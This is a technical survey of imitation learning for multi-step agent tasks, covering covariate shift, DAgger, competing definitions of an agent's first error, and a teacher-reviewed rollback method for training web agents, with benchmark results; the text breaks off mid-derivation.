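# Finding the first error and rolling back to a good prefix in imitation learning for sequential tasks

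## Why one early mistake can ruin an imitated task

Imitation learning trains an agent to do a task by copying a more capable performer. Researchers have used it for robots, self-driving cars and video games, and more recently to teach small language models to use tools the way large ones do. It has long been weak on tasks that require many decisions in a row, because each action changes what the agent sees next. One early mistake can lead the agent into situations that its training examples never covered, where it makes more mistakes. In one family of methods, a stronger reviewer looks for the first harmful step in the agent's attempt, returns to the point just before it and supplies a better action.

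In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, for example, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to fix bugs in codebases. The agent searches the file system, reads and edits files, runs commands and submits a patch, which can take up to 80 turns. The model being trained is the *student*, which must act without help after training. The *teacher* is a stronger model that corrects it during training. The full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is a *trajectory*, and the part before a given step is a *prefix*. A *verifier*, here the project's unit tests, checks whether the finished patch works. In one trajectory, the student spent the first 29 turns looking for the bug without finding it. The teacher then took over with those 29 turns still in its context, found the bug, wrote and tested a patch, and solved the task.

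### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

The simplest way to train the student is *behaviour cloning*. The teacher performs the task many times, and the student learns by ordinary supervised training to predict the teacher's action at each step. For a language agent the state $s_t$ at step $t$ is the whole history so far: the task prompt and every earlier action and observation, as Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) define it in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. With $a_t$ for the teacher's action and $\pi_\theta$ for the student's policy, the loss is

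$$L_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D_T}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau|} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $D_T$ is the set of teacher trajectories. The student pays the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's action, summed over the steps. This is the *log loss*, and it matters later that the sum runs over whole trajectories.

Every state in that sum comes from the teacher's attempts. When the student acts alone, its states come from its own actions, and the difference between the two sets of states is called *covariate shift*. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example from the video game Super Mario Bros. The teacher, a near-optimal planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so no training example showed Mario standing right against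 one. The cloned controller often got stuck in that position. Collecting more of the teacher's play did not help, because the teacher never got stuck.

Language agents face covariate shift in two places. The codebase may be in a state the teacher would never have produced, and the student's input for its next action includes its own earlier text, along with any wrong guesses. Lauffer and colleagues converted trajectories into numerical representations and found that the shift grows as an attempt goes on.

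### How fast the damage can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the excess cost of the student over the teacher can grow with the square of the number of steps. The argument is short. Take a task of $H$ steps (the *horizon*) in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and suppose that at any step the student disagrees with the teacher with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on the states the teacher visits. The student then leaves the teacher's path for the first time at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. From there on its training guarantees nothing, and in the worst case it pays the full price for each of the $H-t$ steps that remain. Adding over all $t$ gives

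$$\text{excess cost} \;\le\; \varepsilon\,[(H-1) + (H-2) + \dots + 0] \;=\; \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon.$$

*From Correction to Mastery* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this form, while Ross and colleagues state the looser bound $H^2\varepsilon$. The sum above doesn't count the wrong step itself. Counting it changes the factor to $H(H+1)/2$, which makes little difference for long tasks.

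In a 20-step task with an error rate of 5%, the student's chance of making no errors is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. The quadratic bound on the excess is $190 \times 0.05 = 9.5$, nearly half the steps in the task. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the excess would be at most $H\varepsilon = 1$. For an 80-step task with an error rate of 1%, the quadratic bound is 31.6 and the linear bound is 0.8.

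In the 20-step case, the upper bound of 9.5 lost steps is somewhat pessimistic but of the right size. If errors occur independently and every step after the first error is lost, the expected loss is about 7.2 steps. Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 sequence-prediction example by Matti Kääriäinen, in which the learner predicts each output from the one before. One slip makes every later prediction wrong until another slip happens to make them right again. With the same 20 steps and 5% error rate, his formula gives about 6 expected mistakes, where a naive count would give 1. Quadratic growth does occur, but only in tasks where mistakes persist.

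### DAgger and the price of one wrong action

Since the trouble comes from states that the teacher never visits, an obvious remedy is to ask the teacher about the states that the student does visit. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, does this in rounds:

1. Roll out a mixture of the two policies. At each step of round $i$ the teacher acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the student with probability $1-\beta_i$. In the first round $\beta_1$ is usually 1, so the round amounts to behaviour cloning.
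2. Label the visited states. For each one, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken. These labels are for training only, and the trajectory goes on with whatever action the mixture took.
3. Aggregate. The new pairs of state and action join the pairs from all earlier rounds.
4. Retrain the student on the whole collection, lower $\beta$ and start again. At the end, keep the student that does best on validation.

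The simplest schedule sets $\beta$ to zero after the first round. Ross and colleagues tried it on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human teacher and a track floating in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of data, since the human's laps were all alike and included no recoveries from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, of about 1,000 labelled images each, the kart no longer fell off. In Mario, where a stage is about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the same schedule reached 2,980 units on average. Halving $\beta$ each round did slightly better, at 3,030, possibly because with $\beta$ at zero the early student filled the dataset with frames of Mario stuck in one place.

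DAgger's guarantee depends on a quantity $u$, the *recoverability factor*. Suppose the student takes one wrong action and the teacher then plays the rest of the task. Compare the remaining cost with what the teacher would have paid by acting from the start of that step. The largest possible difference, over all wrong actions and all states the student reaches, is $u$. After enough rounds (roughly proportional to $uH$), one of the students in the sequence satisfies

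$$J(\text{student}) \;\le\; J(\text{teacher}) + u H \varepsilon + O(1),$$

where $J$ is total expected cost. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on states collected during the rounds, which are increasingly the student's own. In the quadratic bound it was the error rate on the teacher's.

The proof shows where $u$ comes from. Suppose the student plays the first $t$ steps and the teacher finishes. If the teacher takes over one step earlier instead, the only difference is who chooses the action at step $t$, since the teacher plays all later steps in both runs. If student and teacher agree on that action, nothing changes, and if they disagree, the cost changes by at most $u$. Moving the handover from the end of the task to its beginning takes $H$ of these one-step shifts, and each can affect the cost only with probability $\varepsilon$.

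If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly. In the 20-step example, $u = 1$ gives an excess of 1, apart from the constant term. With $u = 10$, where a single mistake ruins half the task, the excess is 10, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for behaviour cloning. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $H$ and the bound grows quadratically again. Defining the cost as disagreement with the teacher also makes $u$ small, because one wrong action then adds at most 1. Lyu and colleagues use this definition when they derive a linear bound, $H\varepsilon$, for their correction method. Such a bound limits how often the student departs from the teacher, which is not the same as how often it completes the task.

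This is why the value of correction depends on $u$. When $u$ is small, the states after a mistake are useful for teaching because the teacher can show how to recover. When $u$ is large, the teacher's labels in those states only give the best action after the task has already been ruined. The label for the state just before the mistake is then more valuable, and in tasks with irreversible actions it may be the only useful one. A task can have hundreds of harmless mistakes and two or three ruinous ones, but because $u$ is a maximum, it measures only how bad the worst mistake is, not where the ruinous ones occur.

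Early measurements disagree about how large $u$ is for language-model teachers. In an experiment reported in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026), the teacher took over from late states in which an untrained student disagreed with it most. The teacher still finished the task, and in every environment it did better than the student did from the same states. But $u$ compares the teacher with itself, before and after the mistake, and beating a weak student is an easier test. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes closer to that comparison by measuring the teacher's accuracy when it continues from a student's prefix. When the prefix comes from an incorrect attempt, accuracy falls sharply, even on problems the teacher can solve by itself, and up to half of the failed continuations end in the student's own wrong answer. Apparently, a misleading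 history can mislead the teacher too. However, the teacher in the software example recovered even though it was not told that another model had written its first 29 turns.

### The objection that the horizon need not matter

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against behaviour cloning. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that behaviour cloning with the log loss can avoid dependence on the horizon $H$. Li and Zhang (2024) restate the result in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* for a teacher that always takes the same action in the same state. With $N$ teacher trajectories, $B$ candidate policies and a total reward of at most $R$ per attempt, the student falls short of the teacher by at most about $R \log B / N$, which does not include $H$.

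The two results are compatible. The older one bounds the harm that a given error rate per step can do, while the newer one bounds the error that remains after training on $N$ whole trajectories. A longer trajectory contains more labelled actions, and because the log loss sums over all of them, it bounds the chance that the student leaves the teacher's path *anywhere* in the attempt. That chance is at most $H\varepsilon$, and training on more trajectories reduces it as a single quantity. $R$ then limits the harm from a departure.

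This fits many agent tasks fairly well. If the verifier reports only pass or fail, then $R$ is 1, and a failed attempt has a cost of 1 whether the mistake came at step 2 or step 19. In the 20-step example, the cloned student's failure rate exceeds the teacher's by at most 0.64, the chance of making any error. That is still a poor agent, but the figure of 9.5 has no meaning when an attempt can cost at most 1. The quadratic bound applies in full only when costs keep accumulating, as with wasted turns or a kart that keeps falling off.

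The result requires three conditions, though. The total reward must not grow with the horizon. The set of candidate policies must stay manageable, for instance because the same network is used at every step. That set must also contain the teacher's policy, meaning the student can represent what the teacher does.

The last condition is doubtful when a small model learns from a large one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without it. The paper measures the gap between student and teacher by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Even if some available student lies within $\varepsilon^2$ of the teacher, training with the log loss can return one whose distance grows with the horizon $H$, like $\varepsilon^2 H$, until it reaches a constant.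 The same barrier holds for every objective that adds up a loss per step, including those of interactive methods such as DAgger. An estimator that escapes it exists, but it requires too much computation to be practical.

Li and Zhang count the individual states a teacher labels, whereas Foster and his co-authors counted whole trajectories, a measure on which no interactive method can beat behaviour cloning in general. Li and Zhang's algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current student, picks one visited state at random, asks the teacher for the right action there and updates at once. With $N$ such labels, its shortfall is at most about $\mu H \log B / N$, where $\mu$ is the recoverability factor measured in reward. If an interactive label costs $C$ times as much as one step of a recorded demonstration, the guarantee for behaviour cloning on the same budget is $R H \log B / (C N)$. STAGGER's guarantee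 is better when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$, which requires labels to be reasonably cheap and mistakes reasonably easy to repair. On several of four simulated robot-control tasks, each 1,000 steps long, STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

Another explanation starts with an unreliable teacher. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies imitation from a teacher whose feedback is noisy, which fairly describes most language models. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) lists, among recent results, an exponential benefit from interacting with a noisy expert when the learner is measured against a clean one.

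The case for interaction still holds, but it is narrower than the quadratic bound suggested. It is strongest when the student cannot learn the teacher's policy from recordings alone, when the teacher's effort is counted per labelled state, and when mistakes can be repaired. With effort counted this way, labelling every state looks wasteful. Ross and colleagues already noted that early students visit many states that stop mattering as the policy improves. STAGGER chooses the state to label at random, and its proof relies on this, but nobody has shown that random choice is best.

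In the software example, DAgger would have the teacher provide a label at each of the student's 29 turns. A method that looks for the first error would have the teacher read those turns and correct one of them. A method that teaches recovery would keep all 29 and train the student on what the teacher did next. These methods differ in which of the student's states the teacher focuses on, and the field is divided over which choice is best.

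## What counts as the first error

A teacher that corrects the first harmful step needs a test for harm. Researchers use at least five, and on the same attempt these can pick different steps:

- The *first departure* is the first action that differs from what the teacher would have done in the same state.
- The *first illegal action* is the first one that the environment does not allow, such as walking through a wall.
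- The *first setback* is the first action that lengthens the shortest remaining solution. Write $L(s)$ for the smallest number of turns that can still complete the task from state $s$, with $L(s) = \infty$ once the task is unsolvable. The first setback is then the earliest turn $t$ with $L(s_{t+1}) > L(s_t)$. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTOPD*, use this definition.
- The *first lost chance* is the first action that lowers the student's own probability of success.
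- The *decisive step* is the earliest step whose correction alone turns failure into success.

### One attempt at heating an egg

Take a household agent that acts through text commands and can hold one object at a time. Its goal is a heated egg on the table. Six turns are enough: go to the counter, take the egg, go to the microwave, heat the egg, go to the table, put the egg down. So $L = 6$ at the start. The student does this instead:

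| Turn | Action | $L$ before | $L$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes to the counter | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | Looks at the counter again | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Takes a tomato | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | Tries to take the egg with a full hand, and the environment refuses | 6 | 6 |

The first departure is turn 2, where the teacher would have taken the egg. The first setback is turn 3, because the student must now put the tomato down before it can pick up anything else. The first illegal action is turn 4.

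The choice changes what the student learns. If the teacher rolls back to just before turn 4, the student is still holding the tomato, and the best correction is to put it down. If the teacher rolls back to just before turn 3, the correction is to take the egg.

Turn 2 is wasted, since a useful action would have lowered $L$ by one, but it is not a setback because it leaves $L$ unchanged. This matters when turns are limited, because a student that keeps looking at the counter until time runs out fails without a single setback. Such failures seem to be common. When He and colleagues ran three language models on household tasks of this kind with a limit of 30 turns, 107 of the 262 failed attempts contained no setback. Replacing $>$ with $\ge$ in the definition would catch the wasted turns, but it would also flag many that do no real damage.

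### Why departures punish valid alternatives

The error rate $\varepsilon$ in the previous section counts departures. This is convenient for proofs, but it is a poor way to choose which step to correct whenever a task has more than one good solution.

*Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026) gives the example of finding a message either through the search box or by browsing the inbox. If the teacher searches, the student's first click in the inbox is a departure, even though it may begin a good solution. Suppose a student never makes a real mistake, but at each of 20 steps has a 10% chance of choosing an equally good action that the teacher would not have chosen. The chance of at least one departure is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Correcting every departure would train the student to avoid solutions that work. If the teacher samples its actions at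 random, its own runs would also differ from one another.

*Speculative Rollback Correction* instead counts a deviation as an error only if it harms progress. Judging progress by computing $L$ requires a program that knows the full state of the environment and can plan from it, and few environments come with one. During training, He and colleagues therefore ask a teacher model to pick suspicious turns and name a better action for each, and they treat a turn as harmful if the student did something else. This test detects departures from the teacher's choice rather than setbacks, so, as they acknowledge, it can flag an equally reasonable action. Search queries, for example, almost never match word for word.

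### What it takes to compute a lost chance

Let $p(s)$ be the probability that the student completes the task if it continues alone from state $s$. In an environment without randomness, the first lost chance is the earliest $t$ with $p(s_{t+1}) < p(s_t)$. One could estimate $p$ by restoring each state, letting the student continue many times and counting the successes. But distinguishing a 60% chance from a 50% chance by two standard errors takes about 200 runs from each state, or roughly 6,000 runs for a 30-turn attempt.

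Even with exact values of $p$, the definition needs a threshold in practice, because nearly every action changes $p$ a little and the first drop may be trivial. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) avoids both the reruns and the threshold by giving each step a learned reward and choosing the step where the running total falls most steeply. This method finds the worst step, which can come long after the first bad one.

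One clear advantage of the definition over setbacks is that $p$ must drop somewhere if the student had any chance at the start and then failed, because it went from a positive number to zero.

It also makes harm depend on the student. After picking up the tomato, a student that readily puts down the wrong object loses two turns, while one that never lets go of anything fails the attempt. A label collected early in training may therefore be out of date a few rounds later, whereas whether a step is a setback doesn't depend on who is acting.

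### What it takes to find the decisive step

*CORRECT* (2025) and *ReCast* (2026) both use a counterfactual to define the decisive step in systems where several language models work together. The procedure in *ReCast* is to keep the history before step $t$ fixed, substitute a feasible corrective action at $t$, run the system onward and check the outcome. The earliest $t$ for which the new run succeeds is the root cause. Actually running this procedure requires an environment that can return to any earlier state, a source of correct actions and a verifier.

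The definition assumes that a correction either works or doesn't, but a student that samples its actions succeeds only with some probability after a correction. When He and colleagues replayed failed attempts and supplied the right action at the first setback, 59% of the replays succeeded, compared with 8% without a correction. At these rates, one rerun per step gives little evidence about which step was the first error. Suppose each of the ten steps before the real mistake has an 8% chance of succeeding by luck when rerun. A search that tries each step once and stops at the first success would stop too early $1 - 0.92^{10}$ of the time, or about 57%.

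The decisive step can also be harmless. In the egg example, if the student had taken the egg at turn 2 instead of looking at the counter again, it would never have faced the choice that led it to the tomato, and might well have finished the task. Turn 2 would then be decisive by the counterfactual definition, even though the second look did no damage.

The word "decisive" has other meanings in this literature. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025), the decisive error is the action that puts the system in a state that leads to failure unless a later action repairs it, which is turn 3 in the example. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) takes it to be the earliest step in a set containing the responsible error and the later steps it affected. Accuracy figures for finding "the decisive error" are therefore comparable only when the labels follow the same rule.

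### When there is no single first error

Some failures come from several small errors. If the student has eight turns for the egg task, which needs six, and wastes three, it runs out of time. Correcting any one of the wasted turns would have saved the attempt, assuming the student otherwise behaved the same. The decisive step is therefore the first wasted turn, though it was no worse than the other two. If the student wastes four turns, correcting one is not enough, so there is no decisive step. Neither case has a setback unless $L$ also becomes infinite when too few turns remain, in which case the setback is the third wasted turn.

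Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 attempts at software, computer-use and science tasks. A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from any path that could still solve the task. About 43% of the failed attempts had no such step, and the failure built up gradually. Where there was one, two annotators agreed fairly well on which step it was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The 43% is close to the 41% of household failures that had no setback, but the tasks and definitions differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

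Missing information can make a sensible step look like an error. Suppose the egg is in the fridge, but the student has no way of knowing this and walks to the counter first. If every step of the walk takes a turn, walking away from the fridge raises $L$, because $L$ depends on the true state of the kitchen. But checking the counter was sensible, and correcting that step would teach the student to go straight to places it has no reason to choose. Rahman and colleagues therefore judge a step by what the agent knew at the time. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) similarly prefers the first step where the agent had enough information to proceed correctly and still went wrong. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) counts a first attempt as legitimate exploration, and labels a set of contributing steps instead of a single step.

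A plan can also be bad from the start. For example, the student may write at turn 1 that it needs to heat a tomato, and then go to the counter. The action is correct and $L$ falls as it should, so the setback comes only at turn 3. *TRAJDEBUG* assigns such failures to the step that introduced the strategy, here turn 1. If a teacher instead returns to turn 3 and supplies the right action, the wrong plan stays in the student's history, and the student will read it again before its next move. A flawed overall strategy was the most common single type among the 6,967 mistakes that Rahman and colleagues classified.

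### A case where a simulator finds the step exactly

In puzzles with written rules, at least the first illegal action is easy to find. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, use it to improve a language model's plans without changing its weights. Their method, *localised in-context learning*, works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete plan in the form of a program's printed output. The prompt describes the program's functions, such as one that lists the moves available from a given cell, but leaves out their code.
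2. A simulator executes the plan from the start and stops at the first action outside the set of legal ones, $i^* = \min\{i : a_i \notin A(s_i)\}$.
3. The simulator supplies the right answer for that state, for example that only north and south are open from cell (3,4). This becomes a one-line example in the function's description.
4. After every ten problems, the method rebuilds the prompt with all the examples so far.

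At test time, the model plans in a single pass without a simulator. The method ignores everything after the first illegal move, because the rules do not define the resulting state and any later errors are consequences of the first. It does not roll back and continue.

Given example corrections from 60 training problems, the model DeepSeek V3 produced legal plans for 89% of 100 test problems on an 8×8 grid with two rooms, and every legal plan reached the goal. Without corrections, 40% of its plans were legal, and the best rival prompting method managed 59%. About 2,000 characters of corrections also did far better than 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems, with which the model solved 9%. However, on the grid, maze and box-pushing puzzles, the simulator also recorded the first legal move that was not on any shortest path, so those results do not come from illegal moves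 alone. The block-stacking puzzle, BlocksWorld, used only illegal moves, and the share of solved problems rose from 48% to 66%.

Kumar and Cohen also varied which error to correct, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on a 10×10 maze:

| Examples added to the prompt | Solved, with a drawing of the maze | Solved, without it |
|---|---|---|
| First error | 57% | 30% |
| All errors | 56% | 28% |
| Last error | 46% | 18% |
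| Correct examples from random states | 51% | 8% |

With 100 test problems per condition, each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the results for the first error and for all errors are indistinguishable. The first error does look better than the last. Without the drawing, examples from real mistakes clearly work better than random ones.

Finding the right step was not enough without a correct answer for it. When the simulator still located the error but a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplied the answer, the share of legal plans fell from 57% to 35%. Randomly corrupting half of the simulator's own answers lowered the share by about as much.

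Checking legality also misses some harmful actions. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, pushing a box into a corner is legal but can make the puzzle unsolvable. $L$ then becomes infinite, though no illegal action ever follows from the push. With corrections, 46% of the Sokoban plans were legal but only 20% solved the puzzle, and such traps may explain part of the gap. In open-ended tasks, error messages flag illegal actions automatically, but usually after the first error has already happened. Rahman and colleagues found that only 35% of faulty actions, which include invalid commands and pointless repetitions, were new errors. The rest followed from an earlier mistake, as when the student reached for the egg while holding a tomato.

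### Origins in structured prediction

The idea of stopping at the first error predates language agents. It comes from structured prediction, in which a program builds a complex output, such as the grammatical tree of a sentence, piece by piece. Collins and Roark (2004), in *Incremental Parsing with the Perceptron Algorithm*, trained a parser that reads a sentence from left to right and keeps a short list of its best partial analyses. Every training sentence came with the correct tree. The first error occurs at the word where the correct partial analysis drops off the list, because the parser can then no longer reach the correct tree.

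Ordinarily, the parser finished the sentence even after losing the correct analysis, and training then adjusted its weights by comparing the final tree with the correct one. With *early update*, training stops at the word where the correct analysis was lost, adjusts the weights there and moves on to the next sentence. This greatly improved the parser. Collins and Roark reasoned that a correction at the point of the error is less noisy, and that abandoning sentences the parser can no longer parse correctly saves time, but they had no formal justification for the method.

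Early update never trains on the part of the sentence after the error. Daumé and Marcu (2005), in *Learning as Search Optimization*, fixed this by restarting from correct partial solutions. When no candidate in the search queue can still lead to the correct output, their algorithm updates the weights, replaces the queue's contents with correct partial solutions of the same length and carries on. This replaces the wrong step with the right one, which is very close to what rollback does for an agent. They also proved a bound on training errors that does not include the output's length. If some setting of the weights separates right choices from wrong ones by a margin $\gamma$, the algorithm makes at most $R^2/\gamma^2$ errors in training, where $R$ limits how much one step can change the features that the program scores.

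Daumé and Marcu had to assume that the program can check whether a partial solution can still lead to the correct output. This is easy in parsing, because the training data contains the answer and there is usually only one correct path to it. Leaving that path therefore also makes the task unsolvable, so two of the tests for harm agree. The two tests can give different results for agents, which can often reach the goal by several routes and can undo some actions, such as by putting a tomato back down.

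Even in parsing, the first error was not the best place to update. Huang, Fayong and Guo (2012), in *Structured Perceptron with Inexact Search*, gave the first convergence proof for early update, treating it as one of a larger family of update rules. Another rule in that family, which updates at the point where the wrong analysis outscores the correct one by the widest margin, cut training time to about a third.

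## Reviewing short branches and rolling back: Speculative Rollback Correction

Daumé and Marcu's program could check each partial solution against the right answer in its training data. A web agent has no such answers to check against, so every check requires a query to the teacher, and the designer of a training method has to decide how often to ask. In *Speculative Rollback Correction* (SRC), the student takes a few actions alone, the teacher reviews this short branch as a whole, and a rollback follows only if some step in it did harm.

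The case for SRC rests on when the teacher intervenes. If the teacher intervenes late, early errors accumulate until the website is in a state from which nobody can finish the task. If it intervenes early or constantly, the student comes to rely on it and learns a single rigid route. DAgger, which asks for a label at every visited state, is close to constant intervention, while correcting a complete failed attempt is the latest possible intervention. With a branch of about three steps, a mistake does little damage and the student can still make progress in its own way.

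*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses the same pattern to speed up text generation. A small model drafts several tokens (words or parts of words) and a large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one. The resulting text has exactly the same probability distribution as text written by the large model alone. SRC has no such guarantee and doesn't need one, because the reviewer should accept good actions that the teacher would never have chosen. Mistakes are also harder to undo for a web agent than in text generation, because a rejected click may already have changed the website.

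### From a branch to a correction

The student is a vision-language model that looks at a screenshot, writes a short thought and then clicks, types or scrolls. Collecting data with it works as follows:

1. From the current state, the student takes up to $K$ actions. The default is $K = 3$.
2. The teacher reviews the branch. It sees the task, some recent steps from before the branch, the screenshot before each action, the student's thoughts and actions, and a final screenshot. It either accepts the branch or names the earliest harmful step $j$ and gives a brief reason.
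3. If the teacher accepts, every step stands and the next branch begins. If not, the collecting program keeps the steps before $j$, discards step $j$ and everything after it, and restores the earlier state by reset and replay.
4. A second query shows the teacher the restored screen and the reason for the rollback, and asks for a correction that avoids the same mistake. The correction may combine several low-level commands, such as clicking a field and typing in it.
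5. The correction enters the student's history as an ordinary action, and the student resumes from there.

In the egg example, the student would walk to the counter, look again and pick up the tomato in the first branch. If the reviewer answers $j = 3$, the method keeps the first two turns, and the teacher takes the egg on the third. The student never gets to turn 4, where it would have reached for the egg with its hand full.

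In the terms used here, these corrections mostly teach avoidance, although Speculative Rollback Correction describes them as teaching recovery from states that the student caused. The corrected state comes just before the mistake, and the history that the student reads doesn't include the mistake.

### What the reviewer may reject

The reviewer's prompt combines several definitions of harm from the previous section. It lists six grounds for rollback: the step does not advance the task, acts on the wrong object, creates a loop, strays from the task, makes recovery take much more effort or success less likely, or ends the attempt too early.

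Other rules let the student approach the task in its own way. The teacher must not reject a branch because it is longer or less elegant than the teacher's own plan. The student may use different search terms if they are reasonable, and may do independent subtasks in a different order. When the teacher cannot tell whether a branch is harmful, it must accept the branch.

That last rule has one exception, which applies when the student declares the task finished. Accepting the declaration ends the attempt, so the teacher may accept it only if the task is objectively complete. If the verifier has checked the result, its verdict overrides the teacher's impression of the screen. After a failed check, the rollback goes to the declaration, unless an earlier step was clearly the first harmful one.

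The teacher must also judge each step, not just the final screen. If a setting is already correct and the student switches it off and on again, the final screenshot looks right, but the teacher should roll back to the first click. If the student keeps scrolling without result, the teacher should roll back to the first useless scroll. This catches some failures that the definition of a setback misses, such as the student that looks at the counter until its turns run out.

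But the rules conflict on a single wasted step. Under the prompt, the teacher should accept branches that are "harmlessly neutral", but failure to advance the task is also listed as a reason to roll back. The student's second look at the counter fits both descriptions, so a careful reviewer could answer either $j = 2$ or $j = 3$.

A more serious limitation is that the teacher can roll back only within the current branch. It sees earlier steps as context but cannot mark them as the error. Suppose the student opens the wrong one of two projects with similar names, and nothing on the screen reveals the mistake until the next branch. By then the teacher has already accepted the wrong click and can only help the student recover from it. SRC therefore looks for the first harmful step of a branch, which is not always the first harmful step of the trajectory. The instruction to accept when unsure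 makes such misses more likely but reduces false alarms.

### What the student trains on

The collecting program can continue an attempt in more than one way, with up to four forks and eight endings, so one task can produce several finished attempts that share an opening. An attempt that passes the verifier can enter an archive if it has at most 60 steps, four repeated actions and six teacher interventions.

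The archive uses *quality-diversity*, an idea from evolutionary computing that means keeping good examples of every kind instead of only the best overall. It sorts successful trajectories by length (four classes), most common type of action (six) and number of teacher interventions (four). This gives 96 possible bins for each task, each holding at most three trajectories. These are crude measures of variety. Two quite different routes through a website can land in the same bin, and a few extra scrolls can move a route to a different one. The number of interventions measures how much help the student had, which is a poor guide to how it solved the task. The paper suggests using descriptors that capture more of a trajectory's meaning.

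Training then uses the same log loss as behaviour cloning, applied to the archived trajectories and the corrections in whatever proportion the collection produced them. There is no reward model, and the loss does not use the rejected actions.

On the main benchmark, collection produced 977 successful trajectories and 9,183 training examples. Only 1,301 (14.2%) of these are teacher corrections. The other 7,882 are the student's own actions from branches the teacher accepted. About 16% of the examples are duplicates, which come from the shared openings.

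So six out of seven examples train the student to repeat something it already did. A student can learn effectively from its own successes without any rollback, and none of the experiments trains a student on the accepted actions alone, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the corrections. The corrections do have an indirect effect, because some of the attempts in the archive would have failed without them.

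### Results for the trained student

The main benchmark, from *WebArena-Infinity* (Zhou, 2026), is a set of web applications with tasks that a program can check. Coding and browsing agents generated the applications from material such as user manuals. The second benchmark, WebArena-Lite, has 165 tasks that *VisualAgentBench* (2024) adapted from an older benchmark. The tasks cover five kinds of website, including a shop, a map and a forum. The third is a subset of OSWorld, with desktop tasks in Chrome, the operating system and LibreOffice.

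| Success rate (%) | Base model | Expert imitation | Expert imitation and SRC data | Collection with live teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Infinity | 15.8 | 25.3 | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| WebArena-Lite | 15.2 | 20.5 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| OSWorld subset | 23.5 | 27.2 | 40.2 | 43.3 |

The first three columns show students acting alone. The last shows the expert-imitation student during data collection, when the teacher can undo its mistakes and insert actions, and the verifier can catch a false claim of success in time for the student to try again. The last column is therefore not a test score, but comparing it with the SRC-trained student's score shows how much of the gain from live help remains after training. On WebArena-Infinity, live help adds 17.2 points to the expert-imitation student's score, while training on SRC data adds 9.7. The gains are 16.1 and 12.9 points on the OSWorld subset,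 and 15.5 and only 3.5 on WebArena-Lite.

The WebArena-Infinity gain is far too large to be sampling noise. The scores come from 1,620 tasks (Zhou's summary gives 1,260, so the versions may differ), and the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points if we treat the two test runs as independent. On WebArena-Lite, the 3.5-point gain is about six tasks, with a standard error of 4.6 points, so that result is compatible with no improvement. Grading errors could also matter at this scale, which is why *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports human-corrected outcomes alongside the original evaluator's.

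Nearly all of the gain on WebArena-Infinity came from harder tasks. Success rose from 66.9% to 67.3% on easy tasks, from 42.3% to 56.2% on medium ones, and from 11.5% to 22.3% on hard ones. We would expect this pattern if the method helps with mistakes that matter more in long tasks. But the student also took many more steps per attempt, averaging 28.1 instead of 12.1. Perhaps it learned not to stop or declare success too early, which would also help most on hard tasks. On the OSWorld subset, success rose while the number of steps fell slightly, so longer attempts can't be the whole explanation.

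The benchmark description doesn't mention using separate WebArena-Infinity tasks for data collection and testing, so some of the gain there may come from practice on the test tasks. The designers cite the OSWorld result as evidence that the student learned more than how to do those particular tasks.

They also tested whether SRC reduces covariate shift. They converted screenshots from 100 tasks into vectors and clustered the states from successful expert attempts. The final student reached 82.4% of the clusters, compared with 75.7% for a baseline in which the expert took over at random moments. On average, however, the student's states were slightly further from the nearest expert state than the baseline's. The 100 tasks also look unrepresentative, since the baseline solved none of them, although it solved 20.4% of the whole benchmark.

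### What longer branches save

A simple model shows how the branch length $K$ affects the number of teacher queries. Suppose each student step does harm with probability $q = 0.1$, independently of the others, and the reviewer always finds the first harmful step. A branch then ends in a rollback with probability

$$r = 1 - (1-q)^K.$$

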